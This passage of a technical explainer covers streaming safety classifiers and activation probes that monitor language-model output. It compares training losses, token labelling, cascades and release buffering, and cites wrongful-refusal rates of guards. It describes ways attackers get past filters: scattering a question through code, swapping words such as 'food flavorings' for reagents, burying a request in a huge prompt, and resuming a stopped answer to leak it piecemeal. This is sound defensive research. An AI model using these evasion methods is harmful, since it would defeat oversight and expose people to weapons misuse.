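The sum covers every prefix, from the first token to the complete answer, and each term is the binary cross-entropy between the classifier's score for that prefix and the label of the whole answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$. It acts as a regulariser, discouraging the classifier from overfitting the labels.

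If $p$ were simply the score at the latest token, this loss would push the shared opening in the novelist's two answers to 0.5. Anthropic starts training that way but gradually replaces the latest score with the highest score so far, called the cumulative maximum:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

The weight $\omega$ on the maximum rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training on the maximum matches how the filter is used, because the filter stops the answer once a score passes the threshold, and a low score on a later token can't restart it. Sharma and colleagues found that training on the maximum improved performance. They start with the latest score, which gives every token its own training signal, because the maximum gives a signal only to the highest-scoring token, and this can make training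 unstable.

A short calculation shows what the change does to the shared opening. Suppose both of the novelist's answers have $T$ tokens and share the first $m$. Let $a$ be the score on the shared part, and leave the next-token term aside. In the harmless answer, the maximum can never fall below $a$ again, so the classifier incurs a loss of at least $-\log(1-a)$ at all $T$ positions. In the harmful answer, the score can rise to nearly 1 as soon as the reagents appear, so the loss $-\log a$ applies only to the first $m$ positions. The total is

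$$-m \log a - T \log(1-a),$$

which is smallest at $a = m/(m+T)$. With a shared opening of 20 tokens in answers of 100, the best score falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. A high score on an ambiguous opening is now expensive in training for the same reason that it is expensive in use: it spoils the whole of a harmless answer. The classifier learns to wait, and it can still raise the score sharply when the text turns.

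Waiting increases the risk of partial-output leaks. Sharma and colleagues estimated how often these occur using 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. For each answer the output classifier caught, the researchers truncated the text at the token where the classifier's score passed the threshold, then had a language model judge what remained. The remaining text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The estimate assumes that the surrounding software stops the stream at exactly that token.

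### Labelling the harmful words

The cumulative maximum makes better use of whole-answer labels, but those labels still don't mark where the harm is. A developer can add that information by labelling individual tokens.

*From Judgment to Interference* introduced FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 pairs of prompt and answer that labels each word of an answer as harmful or harmless. Comparing a safety-trained model's word probabilities with those of an uncensored version did not give reasonable labels, and neither did asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words. FineHarm instead uses a rule of thumb. A language model labels each sentence, and every noun, verb, adjective or similar content word in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. Words such as "of" and "the" always count as harmless. About a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful answers are labeled harmful.

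The Streaming Content Monitor trains on these labels with two scorers. One scores each token, and the other scores the complete answer. An extra term in the loss makes them agree:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}}\, c_{\text{token}}\right),$$

where $c_{\text{whole}}$ is the score for the complete answer and $c_{\text{token}}$ is the highest score of any token in it. If the classifier rates the answer as harmful but finds no harmful token, the term becomes very large. In this way, the token scorer learns something about how answers tend to end. The developer then discards the whole-answer scorer, and only the token scorer runs during generation.

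The 7-billion-parameter monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.45, compared with 78.60 for the ordinary classifier of the same size. On average, it read 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%. The provider can choose how many tokens the monitor must flag before it stops an answer. Raising this number from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

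Eighteen percent of a 500-token answer is 90 tokens. Harmful words occur fairly evenly throughout FineHarm's harmful answers, so some of those 90 tokens would be harmful. This also makes early detection easier than it would be if an attacker asked for a long, innocent introduction.

The labels are the main weakness. In an instruction to put on gloves before mixing a poison, the rule labels "gloves" as harmful. The rule also can't represent a harm that depends on how several harmless sentences fit together. The monitor's high scores come from a held-out part of FineHarm, so they measure how well it learned this kind of data. It may do worse on answers from other models or on other kinds of harm.

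### Finding the point where an answer turns

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, marks a boundary in each harmful answer instead of labelling individual words. Everything before the boundary counts as safe, and the rest counts as unsafe or "controversial". The novelist's shared opening would therefore get the label 0 in both answers, removing the conflict between the labels.

To find the boundary, the team has a model write several possible continuations of each prefix of a harmful answer. A version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete text then scores them. The earliest prefix whose continuations are mostly unsafe becomes the candidate boundary, which a language model has to confirm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares this procedure with its own.

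The "controversial" grade exists because providers disagree about what to block. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) explains how the team found controversial examples in a pool of more than 1.19 million prompts and answers. The team split the pool in half and trained two sets of models on one half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one set was strict and the other lenient. It then used both sets to label the other half and marked an example as controversial where their labels differed. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. A provider can run the finished guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets it through.

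Qwen3Guard is somewhat less accurate when it judges text as it arrives. On six public tests of harmful answers, the 8-billion-parameter version for complete text averaged an F1 of 83.6 in strict mode, compared with 80.4 for the streaming version of the same size. By default, the streaming guard acts only after two unsafe predictions in a row, so a single stray prediction doesn't end an answer.

False alarms on sensitive subjects remain its most visible failure. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a guard that stops at the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing one. When they ran the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model on GPT-4o's answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, 28.37% ended in a wrongful refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model reduced this to 11.41%, but it let 23.95% of jailbreaks through, compared with 17.18% for the smallest model.

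### When the classifier judges only the prompt

Even exact labels for where an answer becomes harmful can fail if few training answers become harmful partway through. Lenin and colleagues at the security company Astroware found this when they trained an open-weight streaming guard on 478,532 answers. Of the harmful answers, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, because the models that wrote them tended to comply at once. A guard could do well on such data by reading only the prompt.

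To test whether their guard was judging the prompt instead of the answer, they built matched pairs in which the same prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer, so the guard could tell the two apart only by the answer. It handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In use, such a guard would interrupt a refusal to a dangerous question, or a sensible warning, almost as readily as harmful instructions. Anthropic's output classifier cannot rely on the prompt in this way because it never receives it.

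Lenin and colleagues fixed the guard by training it on 106,043 additional answers. Each safe answer is paired with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, similar in wording and length. About half of the unsafe answers begin harmlessly. For these, a model writes the harmless and harmful parts separately, so the developer knows exactly where the harm begins. The loss gives extra weight to tokens within 16 positions of that point, since these determine when the filter acts.

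Two failed attempts show how easily a classifier can pick up the wrong lesson:

- Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe twins. This halved the false-positive rate but cut recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to treat whole subjects as safe.
- In an early set of twins, the safe and unsafe answers came from different models. Accuracy on matched pairs jumped from 13.9% to 88%, yet F1 on the public tests rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned to recognise the writing style of each model.

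Using twins from the same model and averaging the weights of the original and corrected guards raised average F1 on six public tests from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives from 1,465 to 912. The new F1 is slightly above that of the best Qwen3Guard model for complete text, which has five to ten times as many parameters. But the comparison favors the guard, because its developers chose the types of corrective example partly from its mistakes on those same six tests and also tuned its thresholds on them. Tuning the thresholds on one half of each test and scoring the other half lowered F1 only to 83.3, but this does not remove the influence of the corrective examples. The guard still missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, one of the six tests.

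Labelling the point where an answer becomes harmful is laborious, so some researchers try to avoid it. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, proposes a streaming safeguard that needs neither token labels nor training.

### Predicting where the answer is going

A boundary detector labels each prefix by whether the answer has already become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* argues that a filter should instead estimate how likely the answer is to become harmful. A boundary detector may give "To build a bomb, first you must" a low score because nothing explicit has appeared yet. But most ways of finishing the sentence are harmful, and the paper's filter, StreamGuard, learns to predict harm from the likely continuations.

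For each prefix that it uses in training, the method has four language models write four continuations each. A judge scores the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the average becomes the target:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{m=1}^{16} \mathcal{O}\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ the prefix, $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ one of the continuations and $\mathcal{O}$ the judge's score. If two of the 16 continuations of the novelist's shared opening were fully harmful and the rest harmless, its target would be 0.125, regardless of how many harmful answers with that opening the training set happened to contain. After the first reagent and temperature, the target might be 0.9. Only the last token of an answer gets the ordinary 0-or-1 label.

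Qwen's method and StreamGuard's both sample continuations, but Qwen's turns the samples into a single boundary, while StreamGuard's keeps the estimated risk at each prefix. Each estimate is tied to the text itself rather than to a position in one model's token sequence, so developers can reuse the same targets for classifiers that tokenize text differently. Targets made for a Llama model also worked for guards built on Gemma and Qwen models.

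The table compares 8-billion-parameter guards. Output F1 is the average over six public tests. The three timing columns come from 813 harmful answers in which annotators marked the harmful sentence. A stop is on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The last column gives the share of harmless answers flagged on a test full of alarming vocabulary. The guards in the last two rows were trained on the highest or the lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average.

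| Guard | Output F1 | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest | 79.0 | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest | 80.9 | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Forecasting did slightly better than the boundary method. StreamGuard's F1 was 0.9 points higher than the 81.0 of Qwen's 4-billion-parameter streaming guard, but StreamGuard had also been trained on the training portions of three of the six tests. The choice of training target made a larger difference to the timing. Training on the worst of the 16 continuations produced the earliest stops but 50% more false alarms, while training on the mildest one led to later stops.

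In 91% of the timing test's examples, the harmful sentence is the first one. This is a serious limitation, because a guard could do well on the test without ever having to catch a long answer that starts out harmless and becomes harmful late.

StreamGuard's main weakness is that its forecasts depend on the models that write the continuations. The guard stopped 93.8% of the harmful answers on time when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, but only 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B wrote them. A guarded model under attack may continue a sentence in ways that neither of these models would, and the forecast will then underestimate the harm. Because it relies on forecasts, the guard also stops some answers that would have stayed harmless. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, one in five of the prefixes with a score of 0.8 would have led to a harmless answer.

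### Reasoning about the rest before stopping

FreoStream tries to avoid stopping those harmless answers by adding a second check. A small Qwen3Guard-Stream model scores every token as before. When it flags one, a verifier built from the same model writes a short summary of how the answer will probably continue, then reasons about the answer as a whole. The system stops the answer only if the verifier also classifies it as unsafe.

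To train the verifier, Wang and colleagues cut off answers from a public dataset at random points. GPT-4o wrote a summary of the missing part and an argument about its safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded summaries that matched poorly and arguments with the wrong verdict.

With GPT-4o as the guarded model, wrongful refusals fell from 28.37% to 7.20%, and successful jailbreaks fell from 17.18% to 12.51%. The verifier accounts for the drop in wrongful refusals. Without it, the wrongful refusal rate was 28.71%, while the jailbreak success rate was slightly lower, at 12.03%. The verifier therefore released many harmless answers and only a few harmful ones. With DeepSeek-R1 as the guarded model, wrongful refusals roughly halved, from 19.38% to 9.37%.

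The improvement against jailbreaks came from retraining the token-level guard. Wang and colleagues compute one gradient, or direction of adjustment for the weights, from token labels ($g_s$) and another from the reasoning examples ($g_r$). They keep only the part of $g_r$ that lies along $g_s$:

$$g = g_s + \frac{\langle g_r, g_s \rangle}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s.$$

The method aims to teach the guard about safety from the reasoning examples without also teaching it to write summaries. But both terms in the formula lie along the same line, so if the calculation covers all the weights at once, the reasoning examples mainly change the size of each update and add no new direction. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra training on token labels, which Wang and colleagues took from the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. Attacks that disguise both the request and the answer as a word game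 still succeeded 27% of the time.

FreoStream's judgement can only be as accurate as its forecast of the missing text, and the forecast takes time. The verifier may write up to 1,024 tokens per check while the model continues generating the answer. Unless the provider holds the text back during the check, a user can receive much of a harmful answer before the verifier confirms that generation should stop.

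## Reading the model's internal activations and escalating doubtful cases

FreoStream's verifier, like Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard, is a separate language model that has to process the conversation itself. This repeats much of the work the guarded model has already done in computing its activations, which are thousands of numbers at each layer. An activation probe reuses these activations, so it can be tiny.

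Anthropic looked into reading the model's activations as a way to make filtering cheaper. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained cheaper detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. The result justified further work but not yet deployment, because the tests covered only prompts and the attackers who supplied some of the test data had been attacking other systems.

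### From activations to a score

Anthropic's next version took the probe into the answer itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues join the activations from every layer at token $t$ into one long list, $\psi_t$. The probe multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

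The sum $z_t$ is called a logit. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns it into an estimate $p_t$ of the probability that the exchange is harmful, with a logit of 0 corresponding to 0.5. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the guarded model's weights, so adding a probe can't damage the model's other abilities the way more refusal training might.

A bare linear probe is jumpy, because one odd token can push the sum up. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the logits over the latest 16 tokens during training:

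$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

As an invented example, suppose fifteen harmless tokens have a logit of −4 and one stray token has a logit of 8. The stray token would score 0.9997 on its own, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives a score of about 0.04. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the answer turns harmful and every new token has a logit of 8, the average doesn't rise above zero until the sixth of them. In use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value, so the server stores one number per conversation instead of sixteen.

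The second change concerns the loss. Anthropic labels whole exchanges, so the probe faces the same difficulty as any streaming classifier when a harmful and a harmless answer share an opening. The solution is to give each position a weight that grows with how suspicious the probe finds it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

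Suppose the novelist's two answers each have 100 scored positions and share the first 20. In the harmful answer, the averaged logit is −4 over the opening and 4 once the reagents appear. The 20 opening positions then receive less than 0.01% of the total weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss, even though the whole answer is labeled "harmful". Now suppose the probe makes one mistake in the harmless answer, giving a logit of 4 at a single position and −4 at the other 99. That position receives about 97% of the weight, and the loss rises from 0.02 to 3.9.

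The effect resembles that of the cumulative maximum in Anthropic's 2025 classifier, in that training penalises the probe only slightly for waiting but heavily for a confident false alarm. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weighting favours suspicious positions. A very small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious position, while a very large one weights every position equally and again pulls the probe's predictions towards 0.5 on shared openings. Anthropic used $\tau = 1$. Weighting by the size of the logit regardless of its sign would not work, because it would penalise the probe for being confident that an opening is harmless.

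Averaging and weighting each improved detection on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with people trying to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and combining the two worked best. Probes that used fewer layers always did worse than those that used every layer. The full probe beat a small external classifier and almost matched a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

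### What the probe costs

Each number in the list needs one multiplication and one addition. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues assume 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to about 8 billion for a text classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. That is about 21,000 times as many. By the same rule, the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion, so the text classifier would add 15% to the arithmetic and the probe less than a thousandth of one percent.

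Running a probe adds more overhead than its arithmetic suggests, because the serving software has to extract the activations, score them and return the result while many users are waiting. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead at the company Reflection AI in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They ran the company's Beam model on four graphics processors for 64 simultaneous users and released each token only after its score arrived. When the probe shared a processor with the model, total output fell by 4.8% and the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss in total output to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20% because five processors were producing slightly less than four had before. A provider would want one scoring processor to serve several copies of the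 model to reduce that loss.

A probe needs no separate model pass, so its score can be ready as the model produces the token. *Undercurrent*, an open-source library that Khatri (2026) describes, lets an operator run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can abort the request before the next token, but it may slow every answer. If it times out, the request must either go ahead unchecked or fail, and the operator has to decide which. An asynchronous probe adds no delay, but the model may have produced more tokens by the time the score arrives.

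### Why one classifier replaced two

While Anthropic was reducing the compute its filters needed, it was also fixing a weakness in its 2025 system. People had found ways to get harmful content past that system by exploiting the split between its input and output classifiers.

One attack splits a forbidden question into pieces. The attacker might hide the words in functions scattered through a long program, then ask the model to assemble the question and answer it, so the input classifier receives only harmless-looking code. Another attack has the model swap words as it writes, such as calling reagents "food flavorings", so the output classifier receives what looks like a recipe.

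An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It scores the prompt, then scores the growing answer together with the prompt after each batch of tokens. The scattered question often becomes detectable once the model starts putting it back together, and the classifier can use the prompt's instruction to say "food flavorings" when it scores the answer. In Anthropic's red-teaming, testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the pair it replaced.

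The exchange classifier needed no special training, because Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well when it was given the answer too. Unlike the old output classifier, an exchange classifier risks judging the question and ignoring the answer, as Lenin and colleagues found with their guard. But the system's refusal rate on live traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038% after the switch, which gives no sign that the classifier interrupts every answer to an alarming question.

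The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute because it used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 for both prompts and answers. The older system used a model that size for prompts and a smaller one for answers.

### Escalating instead of refusing

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so paying a good classifier to read all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a cheap first stage screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a costlier second stage. If the stages cost $C_1$ and $C_2$ per exchange and a fraction $f$ goes on to the second, the average cost is

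$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

The first stage can tolerate mistakes on harmless traffic because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic compares this to passing a request up to a manager. The designers could therefore set a low threshold on a weak model and still catch nearly all the attacks in their internal collection.

In Anthropic's first cascade, both stages were exchange classifiers. The second was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The first used about a third as much compute and passed about 10% of traffic to the second. With $C_2 = 1$, the formula gives $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, the same share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. The updated second-stage classifier, with its more efficient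 pipeline, already used three times less compute on its own. The cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts from these rounded figures.

The remaining expense was mostly the first stage, and this is the part that a probe can do almost for free.

### One exchange through the production system

Anthropic built the final version for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose the novelist asks how the pesticide factory made its main product. As Sonnet reads the question and writes the scene, the probe scores the exchange from Sonnet's activations. Most conversations get no further check. In this one, the running score passes the first threshold when the answer gets to the steel reactor, and the system sends the prompt and the answer so far to an external classifier, again a version of Haiku 4.5. In a month of shadow deployment, when the system scored live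 traffic without acting on it, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The following numbers are invented. If the answer goes on to describe the foreman and the heat, the probe might give a logit of 0.5 and the classifier −3. The combined logit is −1.08, for a score of 0.25, and with a threshold of 0.5 the system lets the scene continue. If the answer turns to reagents and temperatures, logits of 3 and 4 combine to 3.45, for a score of 0.97, and the system stops it. If an attacker disguises the text well enough that the classifier gives −1 but the probe gives 4, the combined logit is 1.75, for a score of 0.85, and the system also stops the answer.

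That third case is the reason for keeping the probe's score after escalation. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one external classifier also caught more attacks than combining two external classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights in these comparisons using the test data, which slightly inflates every combination's results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

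### From 23.7% to about 1%

The published compute figures are easy to misread because they have different baselines. Anthropic's 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers is a share of the compute used to run the guarded model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead compares each system with that older pair of classifiers, whose compute it sets at 100. Multiplying a system's figure on that scale by 0.237 gives its compute as a percentage of the guarded model's.

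| System | Cost, older pair = 100 | Added to the cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The last figure agrees with the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic calculated for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The conversion is approximate because the same classifier makes up a smaller share of the total cost when the model it guards is more expensive.

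The drop in compute from 27.8 to 3.5 can also be checked. Removing the text-based first stage takes away 77% of the 27.8 and leaves 6.4, which was the compute used to examine 10% of traffic. Examining 5.5% instead should use 3.5. The second stage therefore accounts for almost all of the finished system's compute, and its share of that compute rises in proportion to how much traffic the probe escalates. Doubling the escalation rate to be safer would add less than one percentage point to the compute needed to run the model.

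### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind also published a paper that month, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only prompts, including conversations of several turns, and did not test whether a probe can catch an answer that becomes harmful partway through.

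Their main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide one harmful request in a large body of innocent code. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,800 score −1. The average is −0.999, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens deserve more weight, but hundreds of thousands of lightly weighted tokens can still affect the score more than a few hundred heavily weighted ones.

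Taking the highest score instead of the average has the opposite problem, because among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will score high by chance. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected lies between the two. It computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight, and then takes the highest window in the prompt. A short harmful passage can fill a window however long the rest of the prompt is, and a single stray token usually can't.

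The table gives results on prompts that were mostly longer than 900,000 tokens. Only the probe in the second-to-last row had long prompts in its training data.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest single token | 0.0% | 44.0% |
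| Attention, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of that length don't fit in the memory of the training chips. The probe in the second row is close to the moving-average probe that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its 13.6% would rule it out as a filter that acts alone, but that figure doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's production probe, which reads all layers, is trained with a different loss and only escalates.

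Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a full language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, and many of the differences between good designs could be noise. But the choice of architecture seems to have mattered far more than luck in training, since going from the plain linear probe to the best design reduced the error more than 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 training runs.

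The findings guided Google's deployment of probes in Gemini. OpenAI also monitors its internal traffic with probes first and then a model-based reviewer, according to the outline of *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### A probe with a memory

The newest design, from November 2026, is Alfano and colleagues' Iris Cyber Probe, which has about 350,000 trainable parameters. For each token, it compresses the activations from one layer of Beam into 64 numbers and uses them to update a small running state. Its score can therefore depend on much earlier parts of the conversation, and the computation per token stays the same however long the conversation is. This matters for coding agents, whose sessions in this dataset had a median length of about 19,000 tokens.

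Its training labels are also finer-grained than Anthropic's. A language model divides each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labels each chunk. When Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on one label per conversation, the probes were slightly better at detecting that a conversation contained harm but much worse at locating it. Locating harm is more useful for a filter that must let a refusal through and then catch the model if it relents.

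With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on about a million labelled chunks of the same kind as the test, while Kimi K3 worked from a written policy, and because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%). On short, isolated requests, text classifiers did better when false alarms had to be rare.

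The probe detected most of the 2,828 harmful conversations, but not always promptly. It first raised an alarm before the first harmful chunk in 10% of them, during that chunk in 56%, and after it in 28%. It never raised an alarm in the other 6%. Anyone using this probe to stop a stream would still have to plan for the late alarms.

### What a probe gives up

Each weight in $W$ applies to one number in one model's activations. Another model's activations are arranged differently, so a provider has to train and calibrate a new probe for every model it launches, and probably after any substantial further training of an old one. The probe is small, but producing its training data means running the guarded model over all the examples. Alfano and colleagues ran 2.1 billion tokens through Beam. A text classifier is much easier to move between models, and it is the only option for a firm that rents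 a closed model.

Probes also seem more prone to false alarms than text classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, a drawback for a safeguard aimed at misuse of chemistry and biology. The Iris probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while three text classifiers flagged between 0% and 0.09%. That test put the probe at a disadvantage because it could raise a false alarm at any token, whereas the text classifiers judged whole sessions. Still, both results favour using a probe to choose what to check further and leaving the decision to refuse to a system that also reads the text.

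It is less clear whether probes are harder to fool. Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Its production system's good results support combining a probe with a classifier, but they don't show how much the probe contributes. There is also evidence against Anthropic's view. An earlier activation classifier did little better than guessing when answers were forced to begin with "Sure, here is", and Kramár and colleagues found that their designs did little against attackers who adapt.

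This question is more pressing in a cascade. If the probe scores an exchange too low, the better classifier never receives it and can't correct the mistake. Once an exchange reaches the second stage, a high score from the probe can make up for a classifier that an attacker has fooled. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that an attacker might need to defeat only the weaker of the two models.

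## Deciding how much text to show before it has been checked

A classifier needs time to score a passage, and the model keeps writing in the meantime. The provider has to decide when the user gets that text. This release policy is separate from the choice of classifier, and the same classifier with the same threshold can leak nothing under one policy and a long paragraph under another. From the longest delay to the shortest, a provider can

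1. check the whole answer before showing any of it;
2. hold each chunk or sentence in a release buffer until it passes;
3. stream, but pause when a fast check raises suspicion, then resume or stop after a slower check;
4. stream everything at once, check behind, and cut the stream when a check fails;
5. show the answer and delete it from the screen if a later check fails.

### How much leaks and how long the user waits

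Suppose the model writes $r$ tokens per second. The software passes the text to the classifier in chunks of $c$ tokens, and each check takes $t$ seconds. The classifier must read $d$ harmful tokens before it can recognise the harm.

Suppose the novelist's answer turns from the foreman to the chemistry while the provider is streaming everything at once. The user receives the $d$ tokens that the classifier needs. The last of them may be the first token of a new chunk, in which case almost $c$ more tokens go out before the chunk fills up and the check begins. During the check, the model writes another $rt$ tokens. The leak is therefore at most

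$$L_{\text{stream}} = d + c + rt.$$

With a release buffer, the chunk that lets the classifier recognise the harm never leaves the server. Earlier chunks may have carried some harmful tokens to the user, but fewer than $d$, since otherwise the classifier would have stopped the answer sooner. The cost is a wait at the start, while the first chunk fills up and the classifier checks it:

$$L_{\text{buffer}} \le d, \qquad D_{\text{buffer}} = \frac{c}{r} + t.$$

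If the provider checks a whole answer of $N$ tokens before showing any of it, no text that the classifier flags reaches the user, but the user waits $N/r + t$.

If a model writes 80 tokens per second and a filter checks them in chunks of 32, taking 0.15 seconds per check, unbuffered streaming can show up to $32 + 12 = 44$ tokens beyond $d$, or about 33 English words. A buffer holds those tokens back but delays the first text by $0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55$ seconds. A 600-token answer checked as a whole takes 7.65 seconds to appear. These delays add to the time the model needs to produce its first token.

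The evidence on waiting described earlier suggests that a half-second delay would matter little. It would double the median wait of 0.55 seconds in the fastest set-up of the chat-tool tests, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng estimate that doubling the wait lowers the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Checking the whole answer before showing any of it would double the wait almost four times, lowering that chance by about 5 points if the pattern holds over that range. The choice hardly matters for a 30-token answer, because generating and checking the whole answer takes about as long as generating and checking one chunk.

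Checking the whole answer before releasing it also suits output that nobody reads as it is generated, such as the results of overnight batch jobs or a command that an agent will run only once it is complete.

The value of a buffer depends on $d$. A classifier can recognise a slur from a single token, so a buffer leaks none of it, while unbuffered streaming leaks the slur and whatever follows. A home address might take ten tokens to recognise, and the buffer could release the house number and street at the end of one chunk before the town arrives in the next. To prevent this, the provider can hold each token until the classifier has passed text that runs at least $d$ tokens beyond it. With $d = 10$ in the example, the first text still appears after 0.55 seconds, but it contains 22 tokens instead of 32. The display then trails the model by an additional eighth of a second.

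When the harmful text is long, the leak per attempt determines how many attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a recipe takes 600 tokens, $d$ is 20, and the attacker can get the model to resume where the last answer broke off. Unbuffered streaming leaks up to 64 tokens per attempt, so ten attempts could be enough. With a buffer, the attacker gets at most 20 tokens per attempt and needs at least thirty attempts. Each of those attempts sets off the filter, so a provider that counts stops per account has many chances to notice the attacker.

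None of this helps when the classifier misses the harm altogether. The user then gets the whole answer under every policy.

### Sentences as chunks

Smaller chunks reduce both the wait and the leak, but the checks have to keep up. If the classifier handles one chunk at a time and $t$ is longer than $c/r$, unchecked chunks pile up and buffered text reaches the user at only $c/t$ tokens per second. The smallest chunk that avoids this is $c = rt$, or 12 tokens in the example. At that size the buffer's delay is

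$$\frac{rt}{r} + t = 2t,$$

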